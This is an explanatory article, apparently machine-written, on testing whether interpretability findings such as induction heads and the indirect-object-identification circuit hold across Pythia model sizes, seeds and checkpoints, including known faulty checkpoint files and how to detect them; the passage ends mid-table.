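# Checking interpretability findings across model sizes and training checkpoints

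## Why a finding in one network needs checking in others

Mechanistic interpretability researchers explain what a neural network does by examining the computation inside it. They usually study one trained network, choosing a behaviour, tracing the internal parts that produce it and describing how those parts work together. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, argues that researchers want general claims about language models but lack clear principles for deciding when a finding in one model holds in another. One way to find out is to repeat the test on smaller and larger models, on models trained from different random starting values, on models from other developers, and on the same model earlier and later in its training.

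### How a transformer works

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The dominant design is the transformer. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the layers as communicating through one shared channel, the residual stream. At each token position the residual stream is a running total. A layer reads the total, computes something from it and adds the result back in:

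stream after a layer = stream before it + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each position separately. An attention head moves information between positions by reading from the residual stream at earlier tokens and writing to it at a later one. Some of the head's weights determine which earlier tokens it reads from, or "attends" to, and others determine what it copies from them. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into a score, called a logit, for each possible next token. Tokens with higher logits have higher probabilities.

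The usual measure of a model's size is its parameter count, the number of weights that training adjusts. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released *Pythia*, a set of models ranging from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The smallest has 48 attention heads (6 layers of 8), and the largest has 1,440 (36 layers of 40).

At each training step, the model processes a batch of text, and the training program adjusts every weight slightly to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. A Pythia step covers 2,097,152 tokens, and a full run takes 143,000 steps, or about 300 billion tokens. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights at one point in training. The Pythia team saved 154 for each model: one before training, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one every thousand steps from step 1,000 on.

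A seed is the number that fixes the random starting weights, the order of the data or both. Trott defines a "model instance" by its architecture, its starting weights and its training data, so a new seed gives a new instance even when nothing else changes. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so head 1 of layer 3 need not do the same job in two training runs.

### Two mechanisms and the tools for finding them

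A circuit is a small subset of a model's components and connections that accounts for its behaviour on a task. One of the simplest has two attention heads, and Elhage and colleagues found it in models with only two layers. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it makes "sat" more probable:

1. A head in an earlier layer, the previous-token head, writes into each position which token came just before. The position of "sat" now holds the information "follows *cat*".
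2. At the second "cat", a head in a later layer attends to the position that holds "follows *cat*".
3. That later head copies the token it finds there and raises the logit of "sat".

The later head is the induction head. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define it by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence, and its output must raise that token's logit. They chose this definition because tracing the mechanism through the weights becomes much harder in large models with MLPs. It also lets anyone test for induction heads in any transformer by running a repeated random sequence through it and scoring every head.

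The second example is larger. In indirect object identification (IOI), the model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small does this. GPT-2 small is an OpenAI model from 2019 with 12 layers of 12 heads. Over 100,000 such sentences it gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time. The circuit that Wang and colleagues describe contains 26 heads in seven classes, and its main line has three steps:

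1. Duplicate-token heads detect, at the second "John", that this name has occurred before.
2. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry that signal to the end of the sentence, where it steers later heads away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads attend to the name that remains, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

Wang and colleagues found these heads by intervening on the model. In ablation, a researcher removes a component's output and measures how much the behaviour degrades. The crudest method, setting the output to zero, gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the output's usual average. Wang and colleagues therefore replaced a head's output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names, which removes the information about who is who but keeps the grammar.

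Patching replaces a component's output with the output it had on a different input. Suppose the second input reads "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". If a researcher copies one head's output from that run into the original run and the answer shifts from "Mary" towards "John", the head carries information that the model uses to choose the name. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, test a whole circuit by patching everything outside it with values from the second input. They call the circuit faithful if the model still answers "Mary". Circuits pass such tests only in part. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the behaviour.

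Two details of the IOI circuit complicate comparisons with other models. When Wang and colleagues ablated the name-mover heads, other heads that had not been doing their job took over. So if ablating heads in another model has little effect, that is weak evidence that they do nothing there. The circuit also contains induction heads, which help to detect the repeated name instead of predicting a repeated phrase, so a researcher who finds an induction head in a new model cannot assume what the model uses it for.

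Many findings concern what a model represents, and researchers often use probes to study this. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some variable from a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. For instance, a researcher could train one on the residual stream at each name to predict whether that name has appeared before. High accuracy shows that the information is present but not that later layers use it, and a flexible enough probe can score well by exploiting noise. Barez and colleagues recommend training the same probe on random labels as a control, to see how much of its accuracy remains.

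Steering changes a model's behaviour by altering its computation as it runs, most often by adding a vector to the residual stream. A common method is to subtract the average activation on prompts the model answers from the average on prompts it refuses, then add a multiple of the difference during later runs. Adding this vector makes refusals more likely and subtracting it makes them less likely, which is causal evidence that a probe alone cannot give. But one added vector may disturb several processes at once, and Barez and colleagues warn that a direction found in one model may not work in another.

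### Why the evidence comes from small, finished models

Elhage and colleagues began with the simplest transformers they could make, with at most two layers and no MLPs, at a time when GPT-3 had 96 layers. Much later work has also used small models, and one reason is the amount of computation that larger ones require. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) notes that the number of patching experiments grows with the square of the number of components. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which make about 10,000 pairs, while the largest Pythia model has ten times as many heads and over a million pairs. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) adds two difficulties for models above 70 billion parameters. Larger models may pack more features into overlapping directions, which makes each feature harder to isolate, and each output may depend on so many heads that no single head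 explains much.

Convenience is another reason researchers keep using the same small models. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses GPT-2 small and the IOI task, for sensible reasons: the right answer is a single token, the templates vary in controlled ways, the model gets some prompts wrong, and earlier circuit studies exist for comparison. Each new study of this kind makes GPT-2 small more convenient for the next one.

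Researchers have mostly studied models at the end of training because developers released few earlier checkpoints. In a 2023 comparison of public model suites, Biderman and colleagues counted one checkpoint for GPT-2, two for Meta's OPT and eight for BLOOM. Tigges and colleagues point out that deployed models usually go through further training or fine-tuning after the stage that circuit studies examine.

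Many newer models also use a different design, grouped-query attention, in which groups of attention heads share some of their weights. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) measured how often intervening on a single head flipped a model's answer. For the most influential head, the rate was 43 to 63 per cent in models with the older design, which dominates the interpretability literature, and 20 per cent in models with the newer one. Searching for a few decisive heads may therefore reveal less about the models people now use.

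Researchers have examined some large models. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) notes that leading laboratories increasingly include evidence about internal features and circuits in the system cards they publish with new models. It also treats findings in small models as possibility proofs. On that view, the IOI circuit shows that a transformer can learn to pick out the right name by a procedure people can understand. We would need evidence from a particular large model to know whether it uses the same procedure.

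### Three questions that need separate tests

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write that when someone identifies a circuit in GPT-2 small, nobody typically knows whether it exists in GPT-2 medium, in a run with another seed or at an earlier point in training. Asking whether the finding "generalises" combines these three questions, and answering one can leave the others open.

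Whether a mechanism recurs in other models depends on how closely it has to match. Barez and colleagues distinguish weak universality, in which models learn the same algorithm but may encode it differently, from strong universality, in which their internal representations also converge. They find better support for the weak form. So a claim that other models also solve IOI by suppressing the repeated name has a fair chance of holding, and a better chance than a claim about the exact vector that carries the signal.

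A mechanism that recurs may still change in form or importance with size. A larger model might spread the computation over more heads, or learn a second way to get the same answer, so that the first matters less. Olsson and colleagues faced this problem when they asked whether induction heads account for most in-context learning, by which they mean that a model predicts later tokens better as it has more text to go on. They analysed 34 transformers and made more than 50,000 ablations of single heads. They rate their evidence as strong and causal for small models without MLPs, but as medium and correlational for large models. They argue that the measurements change smoothly from small models to large ones, and that a shared mechanism is the simplest explanation. This is reasonable, but it supports the claim that large models contain induction heads much better than the claim that those heads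 account for most of the models' in-context learning.

A researcher who has found the same circuit in ten finished models still knows little about whether further training would preserve it, because checking that requires following one run over time. Induction heads, for example, form early, when most of a model's training is still ahead. Barez and colleagues caution that an explanation that holds at one checkpoint may fail at another, because the heads that carry out an algorithm can change while the algorithm stays the same, and because a mechanism can take on a new role or disappear. A probe trained at one checkpoint also loses accuracy at others as the model's representations drift.

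Medicine has the same difficulty with laboratory mice. Three animal studies had linked the gene *Cacna1c* to resilience under stress. The review *Genetic Variants Associated With Resilience in Human and Animal Studies* describes a broader test, in which researchers crossed males of one strain, each with one disabled copy of the gene, with females from 30 inbred strains. Most effects of the disabled gene did not generalise, and for some responses different strains led to opposite conclusions. *DSS Colitis Model*, a guide to experiments on inflamed bowels in mice, also warns against assuming that a gene's role in one strain is the same in another, or in humans. A result in a single strain doesn't show whether the effect occurs in other animals, grows or shrinks in a larger species, or lasts as the animal ages. Drug developers therefore test in a second species, and for some problems they use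 animals that carry human cells or tissue.

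## Choosing a set of models and checking its files

When a circuit appears in one model and not in another, the cause could be a difference in size, training data, training length or some small detail of the recipe. A model suite rules out many of these explanations, because one developer trains all the models in it by nearly the same recipe and releases them together for comparison. Some differences remain even in the best suite, and they grow with model size. A comparison can also fail because a file is mislabeled and contains a different model.

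### What Pythia contains

EleutherAI built the Pythia suite for comparing models across size and training time. Biderman and colleagues trained models of eight sizes on the Pile, a public collection of English text, with the same batches in the same order. At step 20,000, the 70-million-parameter model has therefore seen the same text as the 12-billion-parameter one. They also used the same batch size for every model, although common practice was to use smaller batches for small models. They ran the attention heads and the MLP in parallel at every size, although earlier work advised against this below 6 billion parameters. The models performed about as well as Meta's OPT models of the same size, although the researchers had expected these choices to weaken the small ones.

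A second copy of the suite was trained on a version of the Pile without near-duplicate documents. That version has only 207 billion tokens, so a 300-billion-token run goes through it about one and a half times, starting the second pass near step 98,700. The models trained on the standard Pile do not finish a first pass. A researcher who suspects that a mechanism depends on repeated text can compare the second copy's checkpoints from before and after the second pass begins.

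EleutherAI later added two smaller models, with 14 and 31 million parameters, and then trained five sizes again with new seeds. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci, Muller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2025) describes these 45 new runs, nine at each size from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each run has the full 154 checkpoints, about 7,000 in total across the runs. The model card for one of them, EleutherAI's *pythia 160m seed1*, also lists six runs at 160 million parameters that vary only the data order or only the starting weights.

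The table gives the main dimensions. Width is the number of entries in the residual stream vector, and the learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights.

| Model | Layers | Width | Heads per layer | Width of a head | Peak learning rate | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 6 | 128 | 4 | 32 | 0.00100 | 21,000 |
| 31M | 6 | 256 | 8 | 32 | 0.00100 | 9,800 |
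| 70M | 6 | 512 | 8 | 64 | 0.00100 | 4,300 |
| 160M | 12 | 768 | 12 | 64 | 0.00060 | 1,800 |
| 410M | 24 | 1,024 | 16 | 64 | 0.00030 | 740 |
| 1B | 16 | 2,048 | 8 | 256 | 0.00030 | 300 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 2,048 | 16 | 128 | 0.00020 | 210 |
| 2.8B | 32 | 2,560 | 32 | 80 | 0.00016 | 110 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 4,096 | 32 | 128 | 0.00012 | 44 |
| 12B | 36 | 5,120 | 40 | 128 | 0.00012 | 25 |

The range of sizes and the long runs matter because some effects appear only late in training and only in larger models. Biderman and colleagues found a correlation between how often a question's terms occur in the training data and how accurately the model answers, but only after step 65,000 and only in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters.

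The 1,000-step gaps between checkpoints can still be too wide early in training. In *Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints*, teys7007 describes an early period when the 160M model does worse than chance on indirect object identification. The released checkpoints were too sparse to resolve this period, so teys7007 retrained the model and saved it every 50 steps. In the new run, performance was lowest at step 2,850, between two of Pythia's checkpoints. However, the new run used a different seed, so its timing may not match the original's.

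### How other suites compare

Biderman and colleagues compared model suites in 2023 and found none besides Pythia with public data, a known and consistent training order, and many checkpoints. EleutherAI's own GPT-Neo series came closest in number of checkpoints, with 30. Several projects have since followed Pythia's example. EleutherAI's guide to Pythia, in a 2025 copy on ecosyste.ms, lists Amber and K2-65B from LLM360, BlackMamba from Zyphra, and OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI.

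| Suite | Sizes | Checkpoints from pretraining | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | ten, 14M to 12B | 154 for each model, from step 0 | public |
| OLMo 2 | 1B, 7B, 13B, 32B | public | public |
| OLMo 3 | 7B, 32B | public | public |
| OLMoE | one, 7B (about 1B active for each token) | public | public |
| Gemma 3 | 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | not released | not released |
| Qwen3 (dense models) | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B, 32B | not released | not released |

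Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen come in enough sizes to show whether a mechanism recurs in finished models, but the companies haven't released earlier checkpoints, so outsiders can't find out when it formed. The training data is also private, so a difference between two sizes could come from the data. The OLMo models can be used to study training, and they are closer to current practice than Pythia because they were trained on trillions of tokens instead of 300 billion. But they come in few sizes, and two or even four sizes are weak evidence of a trend. The smallest dense OLMo model is also 14 times the size of Pythia-70M.

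OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its MLP weights. It is useful for testing whether a finding holds in a different architecture, but it cannot extend a size trend across dense models, because its total and active parameter counts differ and either could be used as its size.

Pythia is still the best choice for a first test across sizes and checkpoints, mainly because it has ten sizes, checkpoints from before training, and repeat training runs for five of those sizes. But it is old, so a mechanism found throughout Pythia may be absent from models with newer designs and much longer training.

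### What changes along with size

Even in Pythia, other properties change along with parameter count. The peak learning rate falls from 0.001 in the three smallest models to 0.00012 in the two largest, so a mechanism may form later in larger models because each step moves the weights less. The 12B model also has 30 times as many attention heads as the 70M model, so the highest score in a search for the most induction-like head will tend to be higher by chance alone.

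Training tokens per parameter vary more than anything else in the recipe. Every model trains on the same 300 billion tokens, so:

300 billion ÷ 70.4 million parameters ≈ 4,300 tokens per parameter (70M)

300 billion ÷ 11.8 billion parameters ≈ 25 tokens per parameter (12B)

The 70M model reached 25 tokens per parameter at about step 850, less than one per cent of the way through its run. By this measure, comparing the two finished models means comparing a small network after very long training with a large one after fairly short training. For most analyses, Biderman and colleagues recommend leaving out the embedding weights, which convert tokens into vectors and vectors back into scores for tokens. Doing so widens the gap to roughly 16,000 tokens per parameter for the 70M model and 26 for the 12B model, because embeddings make up nearly three quarters of the smaller model and about 4 per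 cent of the larger one.

The extra training did not always help the small models. Wang, Tang and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics*, used EleutherAI's public training logs to recompute smoothed curves of loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. The 70M model's loss reached its minimum near step 50,000 and then rose, and the 160M model's did the same near step 76,000. The 410M model's loss had no such turning point and was still falling at step 128,000. If a circuit is weaker in the finished 70M model than in the finished 410M model, the reason may be the difference in size or the 70M model's decline over the last two thirds of its run.

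It therefore makes sense to compare model sizes at the same step, at a similar number of tokens per parameter, and at a similar loss. Matching by step is simple because the models have checkpoints at the same steps. Matching by tokens per parameter is limited at the extremes of size, since the 12B model never gets beyond 25 tokens per parameter and the 70M model has only steps 512 and 1,000 near that ratio. A trend that appears in all three comparisons is harder to attribute to the length of training.

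Depth and width do not always increase together either. The 1B model has 16 layers, while the 410M model has 24. It also has fewer heads in total, 128 compared with 384, although each is four times as wide. The 1B model would therefore appear to be an exception to a claim that larger models spread a computation over more heads, but only because it was designed with fewer heads.

The same unevenness makes some pairs useful for comparison. The 410M and 1.4B models both have 24 layers but differ in width, while the 1B and 1.4B models have the same width but differ in depth. The best set is the three smallest models, which all have six layers and the same peak learning rate, while their width doubles from each model to the next. Wang, Tang and Qi compared the 410M and 1.4B models in a study of how predictable the changes in a model's weights are. One pattern appeared at step 48,000 in the 410M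 model but had not properly appeared in the 1.4B model by step 128,000, which suggests that width, or something that changes with it, caused the delay. They could not run the matching test for depth because they had excluded the 1B model, partly because of a bad file.

### Known faults in Pythia

The most serious fault affects the 2.8B model trained on the standard Pile. Li (2026), in *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, compared five generations of 2.8B repositories on Hugging Face, where EleutherAI publishes its weights. In the most recent repository, the weights a program loaded depended on the file format. In two formats, every checkpoint held the same weights, which almost matched those of the finished deduplicated model. In a third format, which splits the weights over several files, each checkpoint was a copy of the deduplicated model at the same step.

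With the first two formats, an induction head would seem to exist at full strength before training began. Anyone who looked at step 0 would realize something was wrong, but someone who loaded only late checkpoints would see a perfectly stable mechanism, a false result that looks plausible. The third format would produce a believable curve from the wrong run. A researcher who then used the deduplicated model as a replication would be comparing that model with itself, and would find perfect agreement.

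*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026), a preregistered study of six Pythia sizes, also found the fault by checking the files. It cites a March 2026 report in EleutherAI's issue tracker that the 2.8B files were identical from step 0 to step 6,300. Li writes that EleutherAI is now fixing the files, so a study's 2.8B results may depend on when its authors downloaded the model.

Li's main question was whether EleutherAI had trained the deduplicated 2.8B model on the right data. Li resumed training from the model's step-0 checkpoint, once on each version of the Pile, and measured which run came closer to the published weights. The run on the standard Pile came closer in every comparison, though the margins were small. As a control, Li repeated the test with the deduplicated 70M model. There the run on the deduplicated Pile came closer, by a margin that grew with training. Li calls this "convincing but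 not conclusive evidence" that the 2.8B model was trained on the standard Pile, and that assessment seems right. If the model was trained on the standard Pile, an effect of deduplication would seem to vanish at 2.8B when the two suites are compared.

The 1B checkpoint at step 116,000 is wrong. Wang, Tang and Qi found that the weights at steps 115,000 and 117,000 are close to each other, while those at step 116,000 appear to come from a different run. A plot of any functional score would show a spike or dip at that step, which a researcher could mistake for a brief reorganisation of the circuit. The error probably arose when someone uploaded a missing file late. In yumpus's discussion *Step 51000 for pythia-12b missing*, users listed the 1B file and ten 12B files as absent, and a member of the EleutherAI team replied that the 12B files were now up and the 1B file would follow. The file list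 in EleutherAI's *pythia-1b* repository shows that someone uploaded the weights for step 116,000 about a year after creating the branch. The ten 12B files were also uploaded late, so they are worth checking too, although nobody in that discussion reported wrong content in them.

The 1B model was also trained in a different number format. According to EleutherAI's guide, the team trained every other size in a 16-bit format called fp16. At 1B, the loss jumped late in the fp16 run and did not recover, so the team used bf16 instead, which covers a wider range of values with less precision. Nobody has measured how this change affects the model's circuits. The different format, the model's unusual shape and its bad checkpoint are good reasons to report trends both with and without the 1B model.

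Sources disagree about which data the two smallest Pythia models were trained on. According to an anonymous guide, *Pythia: what the released paths let us see*, the repositories named pythia-14m and pythia-31m held models trained on the deduplicated Pile until late February 2026, when the standard models replaced them. EleutherAI's 2025 guide lists both models as standard, but EleutherAI's model card *pythia 14m deduped* says the team trained the 14M model only on deduplicated data and that it has no standard counterpart. The model card supports the anonymous guide's account of the 14M model. For the 31M model, the evidence is the anonymous guide's matching of archived version numbers to the deduplicated model's history.

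If the account is correct, older studies that extended a trend down to 14M unknowingly changed the training data at the small end. Any study that counted the original 14M or 31M model as a tenth seed would also have mixed a difference in data with the differences between seeds, because the nine extra runs at each size used the standard Pile.

The evidence is thinner for a fault in the largest models. The anonymous guide, citing a discussion in EleutherAI's issue tracker, reports that the configurations for the 6.9B and 12B models left out a setting for the random starting weights, so these models started from a different distribution than the smaller ones. Anyone can test this by checking the published configurations and comparing the spread of the starting weights in the step-0 checkpoints at each size. A different start could change when a mechanism forms, so until someone tests this, a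 shift in timing between 2.8B and 6.9B is weak evidence of an effect of size.

The last problem concerns the first release, which EleutherAI replaced in April 2023 and still offers under names ending in "v0". According to EleutherAI's guide, the 160M, 410M and 1.4B models in that release used batches of 4 million tokens and trained for 71,500 steps. The model card for the first 2.8B model on Hugging Face also lists 4 million tokens for these three sizes, and 2 million for the others. EleutherAI then renamed the checkpoints to match the other sizes, so the one labelled step 1,000 comes from step 500. The labels therefore match the other sizes in tokens seen, but are double the number of weight updates. A researcher who reads them as update counts when plotting the onset of a mechanism would place these three sizes wrongly and might see a false trend.

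EleutherAI's card for the current model, *Pythia-6.9B*, says the team found no difference in benchmark performance between the releases. But benchmarks are a poor guide to when a particular attention head forms, so mixing the releases is still unwise. Model names can also mislead, because in January 2023 EleutherAI renamed every model to include embedding weights in the parameter count, which changed "2.7B" to "2.8B".

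### How to check the files

The first step is to pin each model to an exact version. Each commit in a Hugging Face repository has a permanent identifier, but names such as "main" or "step3000" are labels that the owner can move to another commit. The model behind "pythia-14m" changed in this way, if the anonymous guide is right. *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) sets a good example by recording the commit that the label pointed to, the date of access, the tokenizer version and a checksum for every file. The tokenizer version is worth recording because EleutherAI warns in its guide that people sometimes end up with the wrong tokenizer, for reasons the team could not find.

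The next step is to compute a hash of every checkpoint. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters. In practice, two files give the same string if and only if they are identical. Hugging Face records a SHA-256 hash for each large weight file, as in EleutherAI's commit *Adding `safetensors` variant of this model*, so a researcher can compare the hashes of a whole run without downloading it, which saves a lot of disk space. Wang, Tang and Qi's copies of the checkpoints took up 24 gigabytes for the 70M model and 436 gigabytes for the 1.4B model. After the download, the program should hash the local files again. In *ASCENT* (2026), which uses several Pythia models, every program hashes the files before loading the weights and stops if a hash differs from the record.

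Then compare the hashes with one another. Xun requires every checkpoint in a run to have a different hash, and that rule exposes the 2.8B files in which all steps are the same. Checking file sizes, or whether the model loads, would expose nothing. But the rule would pass the split 2.8B files, because those do change from step to step. To catch them, one has to compare hashes between runs as well, here between the standard and deduplicated models at each step. Two refinements help:

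- Hash the weights themselves as well as the files. Two files can hold the same weights and differ in format or metadata, which would hide a duplicate.
- Look twice at a match among the first few checkpoints of a run. The learning rate starts near zero and climbs for 1,430 steps, so the earliest updates may be too small to show in 16-bit files.

Hashes cannot reveal a checkpoint that is unique but comes from the wrong run, like the one at step 116,000. For that, measure the distance between neighbours. Treat all the weights of the checkpoint at position *t* as one long vector, *w*(*t*), and compute

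*D*(*t*) = distance from *w*(*t*−1) to *w*(*t*+1) ÷ [distance from *w*(*t*−1) to *w*(*t*) + distance from *w*(*t*) to *w*(*t*+1)]

Wang, Tang and Qi use this ratio, over longer stretches of training, to describe how direct the path is. It equals 1 if the three checkpoints lie on a straight line and 0.71 if the two steps are equally long and at right angles. If the middle checkpoint is foreign, both steps are long while the outer two checkpoints remain close, so the ratio falls towards zero.

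Suppose the outer checkpoints have a cosine similarity of 0.999, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way, and the middle checkpoint has a similarity of 0.45 to each of them, about what Li found between two separate 2.8B runs. If all three vectors have the same length, *D* is 0.02. Ordinary values of *D* differ between models and stages of training, so it makes sense to compare each value with others from the same part of the run.

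A low value could also come from a real disturbance in training rather than a bad file. To tell which, a study can compute the model's loss on a fixed text at the suspect step and its neighbours, and check the public training log. If the loss computed from the file jumps at a step where the log is smooth, the file is the more likely cause. The study should then drop that checkpoint and every measurement that uses it. Each of Wang, Tang and Qi's measurements uses five earlier checkpoints, so because of one bad file at step 116,000 they lost every measurement from that step up to step 121,000.

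## Stating a finding so that another model can fail it

A claim such as "head 1 of layer 3 attends to the previous token" describes one network precisely but tells us almost nothing about any other. Head numbers are arbitrary because a layer adds up its heads' outputs, and the order of the terms doesn't affect the sum. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* that swapping two units in a layer and adjusting the weights to match leaves the network's behaviour unchanged.

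Layer numbers carry some meaning because each layer builds on the ones before it, as Trott notes in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*. But models differ in depth, so layer 3 is halfway through the six-layer Pythia-14M and an eighth of the way through the 24-layer Pythia-410M.

### Five kinds of correspondence

Neuroscientists have a similar problem. No two brains match cell for cell, so they compare cells by function, timing, connections and gene expression. Trott adapts this approach to neural networks and proposes five ways mechanisms in two models might correspond. The table applies each to induction heads and adds a result that would refute the claim.

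| Kind | Example claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Every Pythia model has heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. | A model that continues repeated sequences well but has no such head |
| Developmental | These heads appear after about 2 billion tokens of training. | A model in which they appear only after 20 billion |
| Positional | They lie about halfway through the layers. | A model in which they are all in the last layer |
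| Relational | They depend on a previous-token head in an earlier layer. | A model in which they still work after a researcher ablates every previous-token head |
| Configurational | Their weights lie in the same region of weight space. | A model whose induction heads resemble those of other models no more than random heads do |

Of the five, Trott considers only functional correspondence strictly necessary. This seems right, because two heads can do the same job in different layers, and heads in the same layer can do different jobs. The other four are still worth stating separately, since each can fail while the rest hold. The configurational claim is the hardest to test across sizes, because heads in models of different widths have different numbers of weights.

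Trott argues that induction heads meet the first four criteria, but the evidence for the one about position is weak. Olsson and colleagues found induction heads in the last layer of small models without MLPs, and mostly in the second-to-last layer of five- and six-layer models with MLPs. In models with 24 and 40 layers, most were in the first half of the layers. Trott also counts the relational criterion as met by definition, so no model could fail it. A researcher who defines induction heads by their behaviour, as Olsson and colleagues do, can test whether these heads depend on previous-token heads.

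### Trott's test on previous-token heads

Trott tested the developmental and positional kinds on previous-token heads. For head *h* and a sentence of *n* tokens, the score is

*R*(*h*) = [*A*(2, 1) + *A*(3, 2) + … + *A*(*n*, *n*−1)] ÷ (*n* − 1)

where *A*(*i*, *j*) is the share of the head's attention at token *i* that goes to token *j*. A head that always attends to the previous token scores 1. Trott computed this score on sentences from ten English stories for four Pythia sizes (14M, 70M, 160M and 410M), with nine seeds each, at 16 checkpoints. Each model's result at a checkpoint was the score of its best head.

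In all four sizes, the best score rose sharply near step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. A single smooth curve fitted to all the runs, with only the logarithm of the training step as input, accounted for 95 per cent of the variation (R² = 0.95). The correlation between two runs' curves averaged 0.99 within a size and 0.95 across sizes. In larger models, the score began to rise slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached a higher peak.

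Runs agreed less on position. In Pythia-14M, the best head was in layer 3 with some seeds and in layer 4 with others. Across sizes, there was only some evidence of a peak in the middle layers. Trott also measured the ratio of a head's attention to the previous token to its attention to the current one. With this ratio, the timing results stayed the same but the positional results changed, so the evidence on position is weak in either direction.

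The R² makes the agreement on timing look more exact than it is. Twelve of the 16 checkpoints are at or before step 1,000, and the later ones are far apart. Most checkpoints therefore fall well before the rise or well after it, and any two runs whose scores rise in the same gap will have similar curves. The data support an onset between steps 512 and 2,000, which is still notably consistent across 36 training runs.

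Trott did not test whether the models use these heads. A head can attend to the previous token without writing anything that later layers need. *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, a 2026 study that traces mechanisms back to training examples, reports that a score based only on attention was worse at finding the examples that promote induction heads than a score that also covered what the head writes.

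Attention scores can also make one function look like another. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, looked for heads that help a model distinguish the meat in "marinated lamb" from the animal in "friendly lamb". In Pythia-14M, one head in layer 3 directed 76 per cent of its attention from the noun to the adjective. When the researchers changed the phrase to "friendly sort of lamb", the head attended mainly to "of", as a previous-token head would. Several heads in Pythia-410M passed this test and others, but ablating the six most promising had about a thirtieth of the effect seen in the 14M model, and no clear effect in the layer that best separated the meanings.

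### How the number of heads biases the result

The higher peak in Trott's larger models may come partly from chance, since the best of 384 heads in Pythia-410M will tend to outscore the best of 24 in Pythia-14M. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, analyse the same problem in studies that compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. If there is no real similarity, the expected best score among *M* comparisons is at most

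*μ* + *C* × *σ* × √(log *M*)

where *μ* is the average score, *σ* measures the spread of chance scores and *C* is a constant. For a sense of scale, suppose that head scores were independent draws from a normal distribution. The best of 24 would then average about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 384 about 3.0. Real heads are neither independent nor random, so this gives the direction of the bias and not its size. The same bias could contribute to the earlier onset, since with more heads it is likelier that one of them specialises early.

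A fixed threshold has the same weakness. If a head without the mechanism has a 1 per cent chance of passing, and heads pass independently, the chance of at least one false pass is 21 per cent in Pythia-14M and 98 per cent in Pythia-410M.

One alternative is to select a fixed share of each model's heads. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, take the top 2 per cent, which is one head in Pythia-70M and 24 in the largest GPT-2. This is a reasonable way to choose heads for ablation, but it cannot show that a mechanism is absent, because every model has a top 2 per cent.

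Ablation thresholds tend to favour small models instead. Ablating one head of 24 removes a much larger share of the network than ablating one of 384, and a larger network is more likely to have other heads that can do the same work. A study that scores the best head and then ablates it could therefore find that the head scores higher in larger models but ablating it has less effect, even if the mechanism doesn't change with size. Rivière and Trott, whose results fit this pattern, suggest overlap between heads as one explanation.

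Gröger and colleagues correct for selection by repeating the whole search on scrambled data. They shuffle the inputs so that no real correspondence remains, find the best score again, and do this *K* times. Then

*p* = (1 + number of scrambled searches that match or beat the real best score) ÷ (*K* + 1)

A model with more heads also gets more chances in the scrambled searches, which raises the score its real search has to beat. Gröger and colleagues applied their corrections to earlier evidence that networks' representations converge as the networks grow. The trend largely disappeared for measures of overall similarity, but agreement about which inputs are each other's nearest neighbours remained. The trend in overall similarity had come mainly from two biases, the one from searching more layers and a similar one from wider layers, so this kind of error can be large enough to create an apparent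 scaling result.

Overlap between sets of heads also needs a baseline. Two random sets of 20 heads share 2.8 heads on average in a model with 144 heads, but only 0.28 in a model with 1,440. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) compares the overlap in each of two models with the overlap expected from randomly chosen heads in that model, and finds far more than chance in both.

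### How the level of detail decides the answer

Two circuits can have different connections and still carry out the same computation. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a copying task in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. The model reads five random words, a target word, ten distractors and then the first five words again, and should continue with the target. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to very common in Pythia's training data, and added a control that sampled words by their frequency.

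They found the circuits with a program called ACDC, which patches the connections between components one by one and discards those that barely affect the model's output. They used five Pythia sizes from 70M to 1.4B, five conditions and three fresh samples of words for each, which gave 75 circuits. The overlap in the table is the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either.

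| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy on own band | Accuracy on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
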